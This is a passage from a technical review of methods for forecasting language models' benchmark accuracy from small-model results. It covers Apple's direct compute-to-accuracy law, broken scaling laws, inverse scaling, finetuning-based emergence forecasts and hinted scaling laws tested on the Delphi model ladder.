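To test whether a task behaves the same way in another laboratory's models, the team compared Gadre's results with those of DataDecide, a 2025 study of pretraining data by Magnusson and colleagues. They used 200 DataDecide checkpoints, spanning five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training datasets and eight points during training. They measured every model's loss on the same text, C4, so that they could plot all the results on one axis.

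The two studies had ten tasks in common. Lourie's team set aside Social IQa because the software behind at least some of Gadre's tests had the wrong answers marked as correct. They highlight three tasks that behaved differently in the two studies:

- **CommonsenseQA** was nonmonotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide's.
- **BoolQ**, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide's results, while a trend was visible in Gadre's.
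- **MMLU** improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

The BoolQ result arose because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of loss. If accuracy rises by 4 points when loss falls by a full nat, models within a quarter of a nat of each other differ in accuracy by only about 1 point, which noise can easily hide. Gadre's models covered a wider range of loss.

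CommonsenseQA is harder to explain because the studies differed in many ways. Gadre's version had fewer answer options, which raises the score from guessing. The studies also used different network designs, prompts and numbers of worked examples, and didn't always present questions in the same format. Format alone could make a large difference, as it did for Bhagia's small models on MMLU. Nobody has changed these details one at a time for CommonsenseQA, so we don't know which mattered.

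This makes it misleading to call a task predictable or unpredictable without describing the setup. It is also mildly encouraging, because a developer can choose the test format and the range of models in the fit. Lourie and his coauthors recommend that researchers check for a trend in their own setting before relying on one. They also warn that Gadre's and Magnusson's projects may share biases that they missed.

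### Changing the text used to measure loss

Plotting accuracy against loss requires choosing held-out text on which to measure loss, and Lourie and colleagues found that this choice can change which training text looks better. They compared Gadre's models trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama, measuring loss first on C4 and then on code in 100 programming languages. The tasks were HellaSwag and CoQA, which asks a series of conversational questions about a passage.

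| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both sets of models follow the same curve | Models trained on C4 look much better |
| CoQA | Models trained on RedPajama look better | Models trained on C4 look better |

"Better" here means more accurate at the same loss. Changing the held-out text moves each model's point sideways on the plot without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model trained on C4 and a model trained on RedPajama both score 50% on HellaSwag and have a loss of 3.0 nats on C4. RedPajama includes a good deal of code, so the RedPajama model might have a loss of 1.5 nats on code, while the C4 model has a loss of 2.5. On a plot of accuracy against loss on code, the C4 model reaches the same accuracy at a higher loss, so C4 seems to be the better training text for HellaSwag, even though both models still score 50%.

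This is a serious problem for a developer who compares such curves to choose between training texts. It is a smaller problem for forecasting, as long as the small models and the large one use the same training text. All the points then move together when the held-out text changes, and there is no second curve to compare them with. A developer comparing two training texts could instead plot accuracy against compute, which doesn't depend on any held-out text.

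### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is the most awkward of the six groups for a forecaster, because the task score gets worse as the loss improves. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie and colleagues describe 11 such tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that also produced Hindsight Neglect. They suggest four causes:

- The model repeats a phrase it has memorized when the prompt asks for something else. A larger model knows the usual ending of a proverb better, so it may be more likely to write that ending when told to write a different one.
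- The model imitates undesirable patterns in its training text, such as common errors in reasoning.
- The question contains an easier task that the model does instead of the real one.
- The worked examples in the prompt are correct but suggest a wrong rule, as in Hindsight Neglect.

Larger models later did better on several of these tasks. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei, Najoung Kim and colleagues tested PaLM models on the 11 tasks. These models had up to 540 billion parameters and used up to about five times the training compute of the models in the contest. Scores still fell with scale on only four tasks. On six, they fell and then rose, and on the remaining one they rose throughout.

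Suppose five models of increasing size have U-shaped scores of 46%, 39%, 32%, 37% and 45%. A straight line through the first three scores would predict 25% for the fourth model and 18% for the fifth, which is 27 points too low for the fifth. McKenzie's team also found the opposite pattern, in which scores rise and then fall, so improvement across small models may not continue in larger ones either.

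A model can still do a task poorly after its performance recovers. In many of the U-shaped cases, PaLM's largest model did no better than its smallest, and often the best model was close to chance. Giving the model a worked example, or asking it to reason step by step, changed the pattern on some tasks. But Wei and Kim's team note that most people don't put worked examples in their prompts, so the four tasks that still showed inverse scaling without such help matter.

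These 11 tasks aren't good evidence of how common inverse scaling is, because people entered them in a contest for finding it. The 46 tasks are better evidence because they came from ordinary benchmarks, and some of them also showed inverse scaling. Results from larger models could change how those tasks are labeled, though, since performance that falls over a short range may rise again beyond it, forming a U-shaped curve.

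### Better loss and worse translations

In the Prize tasks, general text loss improved while scores got worse. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found that this can also happen with loss on the task's own correct answers, the measure that Meta and Bhagia's team used.

They pretrained T5, a 3-billion-parameter model that can translate, on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on mixtures of two languages. At intervals they fine-tuned a checkpoint by training it further on example translations. They then measured its loss (cross-entropy) on correct translations and scored its own translations with BLEU and other standard metrics. The model's size stayed fixed, so all the extra compute went into more pretraining text, up to about 131 billion tokens.

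When the pretraining text was an even mixture of the two languages in the task, both measures improved steadily. The loss followed a power law with a floor, and the translation scores followed this formula, where D is the number of pretraining tokens and A, α and β are fitted constants:

score = (log(A × D^α))^β

The team fitted the constants to the four checkpoints with the least pretraining and checked the curve against the later ones. The errors were small, though the team reported them as Huber loss, which doesn't convert directly into BLEU points.

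The results for English-to-French were different when the model had seen only English in pretraining. With 42 million or 210 million tokens of example translations, BLEU followed the formula at first, then deviated from it and sometimes fell as pretraining went on. The loss on correct French translations kept improving, so when BLEU fell, someone who converted a perfect forecast of that loss into a BLEU score would have predicted a rise.

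BLEU rewards wording that matches a reference translation and penalizes translations that are too short. The team checked that this penalty never applied, so the drop came from worse matches. They don't say why the loss didn't reflect this. It may be because the loss measures how well the model predicts each word given the correct earlier words, while BLEU scores a whole translation the model wrote itself, where one bad word can lead to others.

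Isik's team blames a poor match between the pretraining text and the task. They measure the match with a score based on the share of the pretraining text in the source language (P₁) and in the target language (P₂):

match = P₁P₂ + 0.7P₁ + 0.8P₂

An even mixture of English and French scores 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1 for English-to-French, and English alone scores 0.7. A low score doesn't reliably predict that the formula will fail. Pretraining only on French or only on Romanian scores 0 for English-to-German translation, yet the formula still fitted BLEU well there. For English-to-French, it broke down after pretraining on English, German or Romanian alone, but held for French alone. Including the target language in pretraining may explain the English-to-French results, but it doesn't explain the English-to-German ones.

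The failures also depended on the amount of fine-tuning. With 21 billion tokens of English-to-French examples, pretraining made little difference to BLEU. The models whose curves fit badly also had the lowest scores, so the team suggests treating a bad fit as a sign that the pretraining text doesn't suit the task. That seems a useful check for a developer who can fine-tune a few early checkpoints. It is less clear how much of this applies to current language models, which usually see many languages in pretraining and translate without separate training for each language pair.

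### Badly tuned small models

Some scaling laws fail because of how the small models were trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues found no visible law when they tried four configurations (choices of training settings, such as the learning rate) per model size, and an accurate one only when they tried 256. Small models need so much tuning because few of their configurations come close to the best loss. Among randomly chosen configurations, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million.

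By these figures, four random tries have a 28% chance of including a good configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. The smaller model needs about 16 tries to reach 73%. Even this understates the difficulty, because 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard, equal to nearly 0.3 nats per token at four characters per token. With too few tries, each small model misses its best loss by a different amount, and the scatter hides the trend. In the study, the law was still unreliable with 16 configurations. With 64, it was visible but extrapolated poorly.

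This much tuning is feasible because the models are tiny. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes about as much compute as 65,000 runs with 4 million. Lowering the learning rate during training also cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%.

These were laws for pretraining loss, so they don't show that better tuning would make the 28 irregular tasks predictable. That seems doubtful, because Gadre's team had already searched widely for good settings, and the sorting compared accuracy with each model's measured loss instead of its compute. A badly tuned model has a higher loss and usually a correspondingly lower accuracy, so it should land further back on the same curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the optimizer settings hardly moved their curves relating text loss to test loss. Tuning matters more for the first step of a two-step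 forecast, from compute to loss.

Even well-tuned small models support extrapolation only over a limited range. The 2026 study fitted its laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss at 268 million, an extrapolation factor of about 64. To test longer extrapolations, the study fitted the same law to several separate samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because their estimates of the floor, the loss that no amount of training removes, varied widely. If two fits agree on the small models but put the floor at 1.7 and 1.9 nats, their forecasts will eventually differ by 0.2 nats, several times the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

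The same uncertainty can reverse a design decision. The researchers compared two places to put the transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Placing them before each block of computation gave better results at every scale they tested. When they let each design have its own floor, the fitted laws predicted that placing the layers after each block would eventually give better results. When they assumed a shared floor, the laws predicted that placing them before each block would remain better. They chose to place the layers before each block because that design was easier to tune and did better near the scales they had tested, where the laws are most reliable.

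## Apple's direct law from training compute to accuracy

In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple published a formula that predicts accuracy directly from training compute. They argue that forecasters don't need to use loss, and they reported that the formula predicts accuracy on individual tasks well. This is much more optimistic than the finding that only 39% of tasks improve predictably.

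The team ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. About three quarters of the training text came from the web, and the rest was code and mathematics. The twelve benchmarks include multiple-choice tests such as ARC and HellaSwag, trivia questions, grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), and two coding tests, HumanEval and the harder LBPP.

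### The law and its S-shaped curve

For models with the same number of tokens per parameter, the law is:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy as a fraction, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately to each task. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's coding results has the same form, but OpenAI averaged the logs of the pass rates on individual problems. Apple's team took the log of the overall score, so its law predicts the score people usually quote.

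Here is an invented example. Suppose that a model trained with 10^21 FLOPs has a Q of 0.50 and that α is 0.2. Then −log Q is 0.693. Ten times the compute divides this by 10^0.2, or 1.58, which gives 0.437, and e^(−0.437) is about 0.65. Another tenfold increase gives about 0.76. The same law also runs backwards to smaller models:

| Compute (FLOPs) | −log Q | Q | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
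|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.76 | 0.06 | |
| 10^19 | 1.74 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 10^20 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 10^21 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 10^22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 10^23 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 10^24 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The middle column shrinks by the same factor at every step, but the gains in Q rise and then fall. When Q is very small, each step multiplies it by a large factor but adds only a modest amount. As Q approaches 1, −log Q is almost equal to the error rate, so each step removes a fixed share of a shrinking number of errors. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is steepest where −log Q equals 1, at a Q of about 0.37. The constant α sets the slope there, which is about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute when α is 0.2.

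An α of 0.2 is realistic. The paper's table of constants seems to list e^(−α) instead of α, and if so, the fitted exponents range from about 0.13 to 0.37.

The law starts from zero, so the team first rescales multiple-choice scores to make guessing count as zero:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

For most of these tests, they estimated Q_random by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOPs. The estimate was 29% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge, although nearly all the questions in both have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

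The correction can change a forecast noticeably. If a model scores 50% on a test with a chance level of 25%, Q′ is one third. With α at 0.2, ten times the compute raises Q′ to 0.50, which converts back to a score of 62.5%. Without the correction, the forecast would be 65%.

### Adding model size and data

Compute alone isn't enough when models differ in how over-trained they are. For that case, the team borrowed the shape of the Chinchilla law:

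−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The law has no error floor, because the team assumes that a model with unlimited parameters and data would answer everything correctly. For ARC-Easy, the fitted constants are A = 1,533, α = 0.375, B = 2,923 and β = 0.381. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 137 billion tokens, the first term is 0.31 and the second is 0.17, which makes Q′ about 0.62 and the score about 73%. Halving the parameters and doubling the tokens leaves the compute unchanged but lowers the predicted score to about 71%.

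To test this version, the team held back every run above 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and every run with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. The forecasts for these runs were off by 1.8 points on average, compared with 0.9 points for the runs used in the fit.

The team also extended the law to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs works. On HumanEval, the negative log of the pass rate fell roughly as a power of k, and fell faster for models trained with more compute. Forecasts for larger models and for k above 32 were off by 2.8 points on average.

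### Forecasts for the largest models

The main test used models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The team fitted the compute law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, then used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The published list of experiments shows ten of these larger runs. Three are repeats of the largest model, and four used at most about twice the compute of the largest fitted run.

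The average error was 2.0 points. The table also shows the errors for a second version of the law, −log Q = A/C^α + E, which lets accuracy level off below 100% because some benchmark questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

| Benchmark | Error, points | Error with a fitted ceiling, points |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.2 |
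| LBPP | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 |

SciQ, a set of science questions, had the smallest error and GSM8K the largest. The 1.5-point error on LBPP is larger than it looks, because the large models solved only about 11% of the problems, so the error is more than an eighth of their score.

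The ceiling helped a lot on HellaSwag and PIQA, where it came out at a plausible 91% and 90% after the correction for chance. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, it came out at 51%, which the team thinks is unlikely to be right. The WebQS forecast was still off by only 0.3 points. A formula can forecast accurately over such a short distance even if its prediction for much larger models is badly wrong.

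The team also forecast the average over ten of the benchmarks, and the error fell to 1.2 points. That average leaves out LBPP and GSM8K, the hardest benchmark to forecast.

### Broken neural scaling laws

Apple's team compared its law with a more flexible one. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed joining several power laws end to end, an idea they took from astrophysics. With one join, or break, the formula is:

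Q = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The break is at d. When compute is far below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the curve is a power law with exponent c₀. Far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and a is usually the limit that the score approaches. Each further break adds another bracket with three more constants. Unlike the direct law, which always predicts a better score from more compute, the formula can fit a score that falls and then recovers.

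Caballero and colleagues point out that their formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so a good fit is no evidence that it predicts well. They therefore tested it on held-out results from larger training sets. They compared it with four simpler formulas, not including Apple's law, on 20 language results, half of them BIG-Bench scores and half losses. Their formula extrapolated best 75% of the time.

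A forecaster can't fit a break from points that lie well before it. Suppose an error rate follows this formula with a = 0, c₁ = 2 and f = 0.2, which makes the break fairly sharp. At half the compute of the break, the error rate is only about 1% lower than it would be without the break, while at twice the compute of the break it is a quarter of what it would be without the break. Ordinary noise would hide the 1% difference, so the early points determine b and c₀ but contain almost no information about where the break is or how much the slope changes there.

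Caballero's team ran into this with small transformers that learned to add four-digit numbers. The break came at around 415 training examples. The team could extrapolate accurately only if the fit included models trained on at least 720 examples, even though each point was an average over more than 1,000 runs.

In Apple's test, the direct law and the broken law each gave the better forecast on six of the twelve benchmarks. The broken law had a higher average error, 2.5 points, because its misses were larger. It was off by 5.6 points on ARC-Easy and 8.1 on GSM8K. On LAMBADA it was off by only 0.4, while the direct law was off by 2.6.

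The broken law's fitted constants are a reason for caution. When Apple's team fitted the law to all the models, the break on every benchmark came at more compute than the largest model had used, usually 7 to 26 times as much, so the breaks don't correspond to any change the team had observed. The extra constants just let the curve bend more freely, and on GSM8K they imply that accuracy would eventually approach 152%. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes extrapolation from a single fitted curve of this kind as inherently uncertain.

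### The comparison with two-step prediction

Apple's team also made two-step forecasts from its own models. It first predicted the loss on correct answers from compute, then converted that loss to accuracy with either a straight line or a sigmoid. The team fitted all the methods to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and used them to predict accuracy for the larger runs.

| Method | Average error, points | Average relative error |
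|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Broken law with one break | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two steps, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, sigmoid | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The paper describes these as averages over all benchmarks, but the figures for the first two methods match the averages for just five multiple-choice tests: the two ARC tests, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding errors. The second step, which predicts accuracy from loss, can magnify the small error in the loss forecast, especially where accuracy changes steeply with loss. It also adds an error of its own. The two errors can also cancel, but not reliably.

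Compounding error is a real risk, but the paper doesn't establish that it caused the whole gap, and it doesn't report how much of the error came from each step. The paper says that two-step models often fit the smaller runs better but extrapolate worse. On average, however, its two-step models also fitted those runs worse, explaining 94% to 97% of the variation, against about 99% for the direct laws. Some of the gap may therefore come from poorly fitting curves. A straight line is a particularly bad choice for extrapolation because it eventually predicts accuracy above 100%.

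The direct law also follows from two-step prediction if loss falls as a power of compute with no floor and −log Q is proportional to loss. It needs only two constants for each task, compared with seven in the formula that Bhagia's team made by combining its two steps, so it is less prone to error when fitted to few models.

The direct law looks like the better first choice for a developer whose models all share one recipe and one ratio of tokens to parameters. The case for it is weaker if the developer has many saved checkpoints, which can help fit the link from loss to accuracy. Apple's results appear to use only finished models.

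### Why the results look better than earlier ones

Apple's results don't contradict the pessimistic studies, because they mostly cover easier cases. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Bhagia's forecasts were off by more than 10 points and Apple's by 0.7. But Bhagia's team predicted models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest small model it fitted, while Apple's team extrapolated by no more than 6.7 times. Apple's fit also included models with 7 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 billion in Bhagia's ladder.

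Apple's team also dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance before fitting the direct law, because those scores were too noisy. Such scores may explain many of the irregular tasks among the 46. Dropping these runs is reasonable if larger models are available to fit, but a forecaster whose models all score near chance would have nothing left to fit. A score of exactly zero also can't be used in the formula.

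The choice of benchmarks also matters. The twelve don't include MMLU or CommonsenseQA, which were hard to extrapolate in some earlier studies. Apple's team says tests that combine several kinds of problem may still show sudden jumps in accuracy.

To test how much the law depends on training data, the team trained more models on C4, a web text dataset, with 44 compute budgets of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. The law fitted well on the eight tasks where these models scored more than 10 points above chance. The models did no better than guessing on code and mathematics. The shape of the law therefore seems to carry over to other training text, but a forecaster has to refit its constants.

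All the models were ordinary transformers trained with the same recipe, and the team tested them before any post-training. The paper doesn't give a range of uncertainty for its forecasts, so a developer can't tell beforehand whether the forecast error on a new task will be closer to that on SciQ or GSM8K.

The team also tested the methods with less compute in the fit, lowering the cut-off to as little as 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. The direct law was the most robust method, and the two-step methods needed considerably more compute to become reliable. But the direct law also needed a minimum amount of compute to forecast reliably, and that minimum varied by task.

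### A predictor trained on other models' results

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a small neural network instead of a formula to forecast how a language model's accuracy will change during the rest of its training. A team at New York University trained the network, which has 19.5 million parameters, on data from 144 public training runs. The runs cover six model sizes and 24 collections of text, with scores on 66 tasks.

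To forecast a new run, the network takes the model's scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for a sigmoid fitted to each task, even though the team gave the sigmoid the true loss at every later point. The team did not test Apple's direct law.

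The network was trained only on data from models of up to 1 billion parameters, but it also did well on models of up to 12 billion and on one that isn't a pure transformer. The sigmoid and the broken scaling law had about four times as much error on these models as on models like those in the training data. The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow.

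The network kept about 90% of its improvement over the sigmoid with only past scores as input and no token probabilities. Much of its advantage may therefore come from using the particular model's earlier scores, which the sigmoid doesn't use. But that can't be the whole explanation, because an older general-purpose predictor of learning curves used the same early scores and predicted only about as well as the sigmoid.

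A developer can use this network to decide whether to continue a run or which of two runs to keep. It picked the run that ended up better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoid. But it needs scores from a run that is already a fifth complete, so a developer can't use it to decide beforehand whether a larger model is worth training.

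## Forecasting tasks on which small models score zero

The direct law requires small models that score above chance, but a developer may have none that do so on hard tests of mathematics or code. Researchers have tried to get more information from failing models by training them on the task, giving them part of the solution, and measuring how well they predict a solution written by someone else.

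### Training small models on the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on examples of the task. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With only a few worked examples in the prompt, the models' accuracy stayed near chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, much as Du and colleagues had found. After this finetuning, accuracy began to rise at a higher loss, which weaker models can reach. Using more finetuning examples raised the threshold further.

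The team described accuracy as a flat line with a bend in it:

accuracy = g + s × max(L* − L, 0)

L is the pretraining loss, g is the score from guessing, s is the slope after the bend, and L* is the threshold. The threshold depends on n, the number of finetuning examples:

L* = k × (log n)^α + c

The team fitted k, α and c to the finetuned models. They then forecast when a model will start to succeed without finetuning by setting n to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

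Suppose k is 0.05, α is 1 and c is 1.80. Models finetuned on 8,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.25, and models finetuned on 500 examples start at 2.11. With five examples in a prompt, the predicted threshold is 1.88. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 would see no sign of the ability in ordinary tests, but could still estimate how much further the loss has to fall.

The team tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which were all at or close to chance, and used the two larger models to find the true threshold for each task. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true value. Then they removed the later checkpoints from the fit to see how early a forecast would have worked. On MMLU, the first model to beat chance had used 4.3 times the compute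 of the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

These are short extrapolations, and the test for success was generous. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats. By the corrected Chinchilla law, a balanced run of 10^22 FLOPs would need about eight times the compute to lower its loss by that much, so a forecast could pass even if its error in compute was larger than the range it extrapolated over. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats, though. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and the figure of 3.9 uses the earlier success.

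The team also predicted that scores on APPS, a difficult coding benchmark, would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of APPS problems at the first attempt. Results from Meta's later 405-billion-parameter model can't confirm or refute the prediction, because that model belongs to Llama 3 and was trained on a different mix of text.

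Even a correct forecast of this kind gives only the point at which scores start to rise. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will solve 5% or 50% of problems needs a formula that predicts accuracy.

### Giving models part of the solution

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the test easier instead of training the models on it. Their hint level, H, controls how much help the model gets. At H = 0, the model takes the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

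- Truncation puts the beginning of a correct solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% and has to continue from there.
- Masking shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. At H = 0.3, the model can read 30% of the words.
- Logit mixing combines the model with a stronger one, called the teacher. Both give each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and the method adds H times the teacher's logit to the small model's. H can go well above 1, and at high levels the teacher effectively writes the answer.

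For truncation and masking, the team removed the final answer from the solutions so that models couldn't simply copy it.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, including for models that failed without hints. On GSM8K, for example, models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs solved 0.5% to 2% of problems without hints. When masking left half the words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%. Truncated hints helped little until they included most of the solution.

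Raising the hint level, H, also had much the same effect as increasing compute. On a plot of hint level against compute, lines of equal accuracy were roughly parallel, so a given increase in H was equivalent to multiplying compute by about the same factor at any accuracy.

### One law for compute and hints

The team built this exchange rate into a single formula:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)/(1 + e^(−z)))

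z = β₁ × log₁₀(C) + β₂ × H + β₃

A and B are the lower and upper limits of an S-shaped curve. F is a floor that keeps accuracy flat until the curve rises above it. β₁ is the effect of multiplying compute by ten, and β₂ is the effect of raising the hint level by 1. The forecaster fits all six constants to small models' scores at every hint level, then predicts a large model's score on the original test by entering that model's compute and setting H to zero.

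The source of the information can be seen in an invented example with A = 1, B = 0, F = 0, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −47.

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10^20 | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10^23 | 27% | 88% | 99% |

Without hints, both small models would probably score zero on a test of a few hundred questions, since even the better one gets only about one answer in 1,100 right. At H = 1, one scores 5% and the other 27%, which shows how much ten times the compute helps. Comparing the columns shows that going from H = 0 to H = 1 helps as much as using 1,000 times the compute, since the 10^20 model with a full hint scores the same as the 10^23 model without one.

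The forecast depends on the exchange rate staying the same at low hint levels, where the small models' scores are too close to zero to test this assumption. The real data followed the formula only approximately. Under masking, the lines of equal accuracy flattened out across the smaller models. When the formula was fitted to all the models at once, it missed the measured scores by an average of 3.1 points for masking, 3.3 for truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing.

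### The Delphi ladder

The most demanding test used Delphi, a series of models trained with increasing amounts of compute. Will Held and the Marin Community, a group that trains open models, released it in 2026. The documentation for one of the models, Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, describes a single recipe for compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. All the models train on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematical writing. The largest has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens.

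Held's team registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance that was within 0.2% of the result. They used runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and extrapolated by a factor of about 330. *Meta Models* (2026) measures loss on a text collection called Paloma and reports that the Delphi team's forecasts had an average error of 0.018 nats over seven larger runs. An ordinary Chinchilla law fitted to the 81 small runs was off by 0.149 nats.

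Task scores were harder to forecast because Delphi models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOPs score near chance on tests such as GSM8K. Marin Community therefore made the forecast in two steps, first predicting the loss on correct solutions, in bits per byte, and then predicting accuracy from that loss. They fitted the relationship between loss and accuracy on models from other developers, some of which could already do the task.

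van Adrichem and colleagues tested this method on GSM8K. With only the small Delphi models in the fit, it predicted a score of almost zero for the largest, an error of 16 to 24 points. Adding 11 outside models fixed the link between bits per byte and accuracy, but the forecasts were still poor when the extrapolation was long. The largest Delphi model sits close to the steepest part of the curve, where errors in the first step matter most. The outside models also have to be better at the task than the model the developer is planning, and a laboratory training the strongest model in the world won't have any.

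### Forecasting GSM8K at 10^23 FLOPs

The largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. A hinted law fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs predicted this score to within 3 points, a 1,000-fold extrapolation. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs to the standard fit reduced its error only to 12 points.

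This forecast used logit mixing, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher. The teacher's prompt contained the correct solution and a request to solve the problem another way. The headline result doesn't depend on a lucky cut-off for the largest model in the fit. When the team repeated the forecast with nine different cut-offs, the average error was 3.3 points. The worst error was 6.6 points, when the fit used only models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute.

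The method depends on training several copies of the small models. Most of Delphi's original budgets had one run each, so the team trained more with different random seeds and averaged their scores. They also added two new budgets. With only the original run at each budget, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Zhao and colleagues had shown how much luck can affect which small models learn a task, and hints evidently don't remove that problem. The extra copies take little compute, since three runs of 10^20 FLOPs use 0.3% of the target's compute. The target itself, at 10^23 FLOPs, was trained only once, and another copy might have scored noticeably more or less than 25.9%.

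Truncation and masking don't need a teacher, but they worked less well for very weak models. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% under truncation, even when shown the entire solution except the answer. In extrapolations of more than a factor of ten, masking forecasts were much too low and truncation forecasts were much too high. The average of the two did well, but only because their errors happened to offset each other.

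### Released model families

The team also tested this average on released models that were already post-trained. They used AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult questions in many subjects. The main results cover Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma-3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on HLE. For each family, the team fitted the law to the few smallest models and forecast the largest.

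The hinted forecast beat the standard sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons, which include Delphi and count each number of small models used in the fit separately. Across all families and benchmarks, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

Some of that gap comes from how badly the standard method fails. The sigmoid was fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which solve less than 1% of AIME problems, and it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100%. That model scored about 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Nobody would believe the sigmoid's forecast given such low scores, so a fairer baseline is to assume that the large model would also score zero, which would have been off by about 12 points.

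These families also provide weaker evidence about training compute than Delphi does. The team used parameter counts for them in place of FLOPs, and Delphi is the only one of the five designed as a ladder with a single data recipe. If a developer trained the larger models in a family differently, the small models' scores can't show that difference, with or without hints.

### Hints that carry no information

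Making a test easier with hints doesn't always help a forecaster. Suppose a hint gives the model the correct answer at random half the time. Every model that can't do the task then scores 50%, however close it is to learning. More generally, van Adrichem and colleagues prove that if a model's hinted score depends only on the hint level and its unhinted score, the hinted scores add nothing to a forecast. A useful hint has to help some failing models more than others.

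The team also treated extra attempts as a kind of hint, with each doubling of k in pass@k counting as one step up in hint level, and fitted the same law. This generally beat the standard sigmoid but did worse than averaging masking and truncation.

Logit mixing can put models in the wrong order. For Qwen2.5 on AIME, which required a teacher from the same family, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones at intermediate hint levels. Smaller models had less extreme logits, so the teacher's logits outweighed theirs more easily, in effect giving them a bigger hint. At H = 1, when the teacher and the smaller or larger model had different top tokens, the teacher's token ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model but only 37% with the 7-billion-parameter one.

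Putting the teacher's logits on the same scale as the student's largely corrected the order and reduced the forecast error for the 32-billion-parameter model from 6.4 to 4.8 points. The team chose this change after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME, so they present it as a possible fix rather than part of the method.

### Measuring how well a model follows an expert

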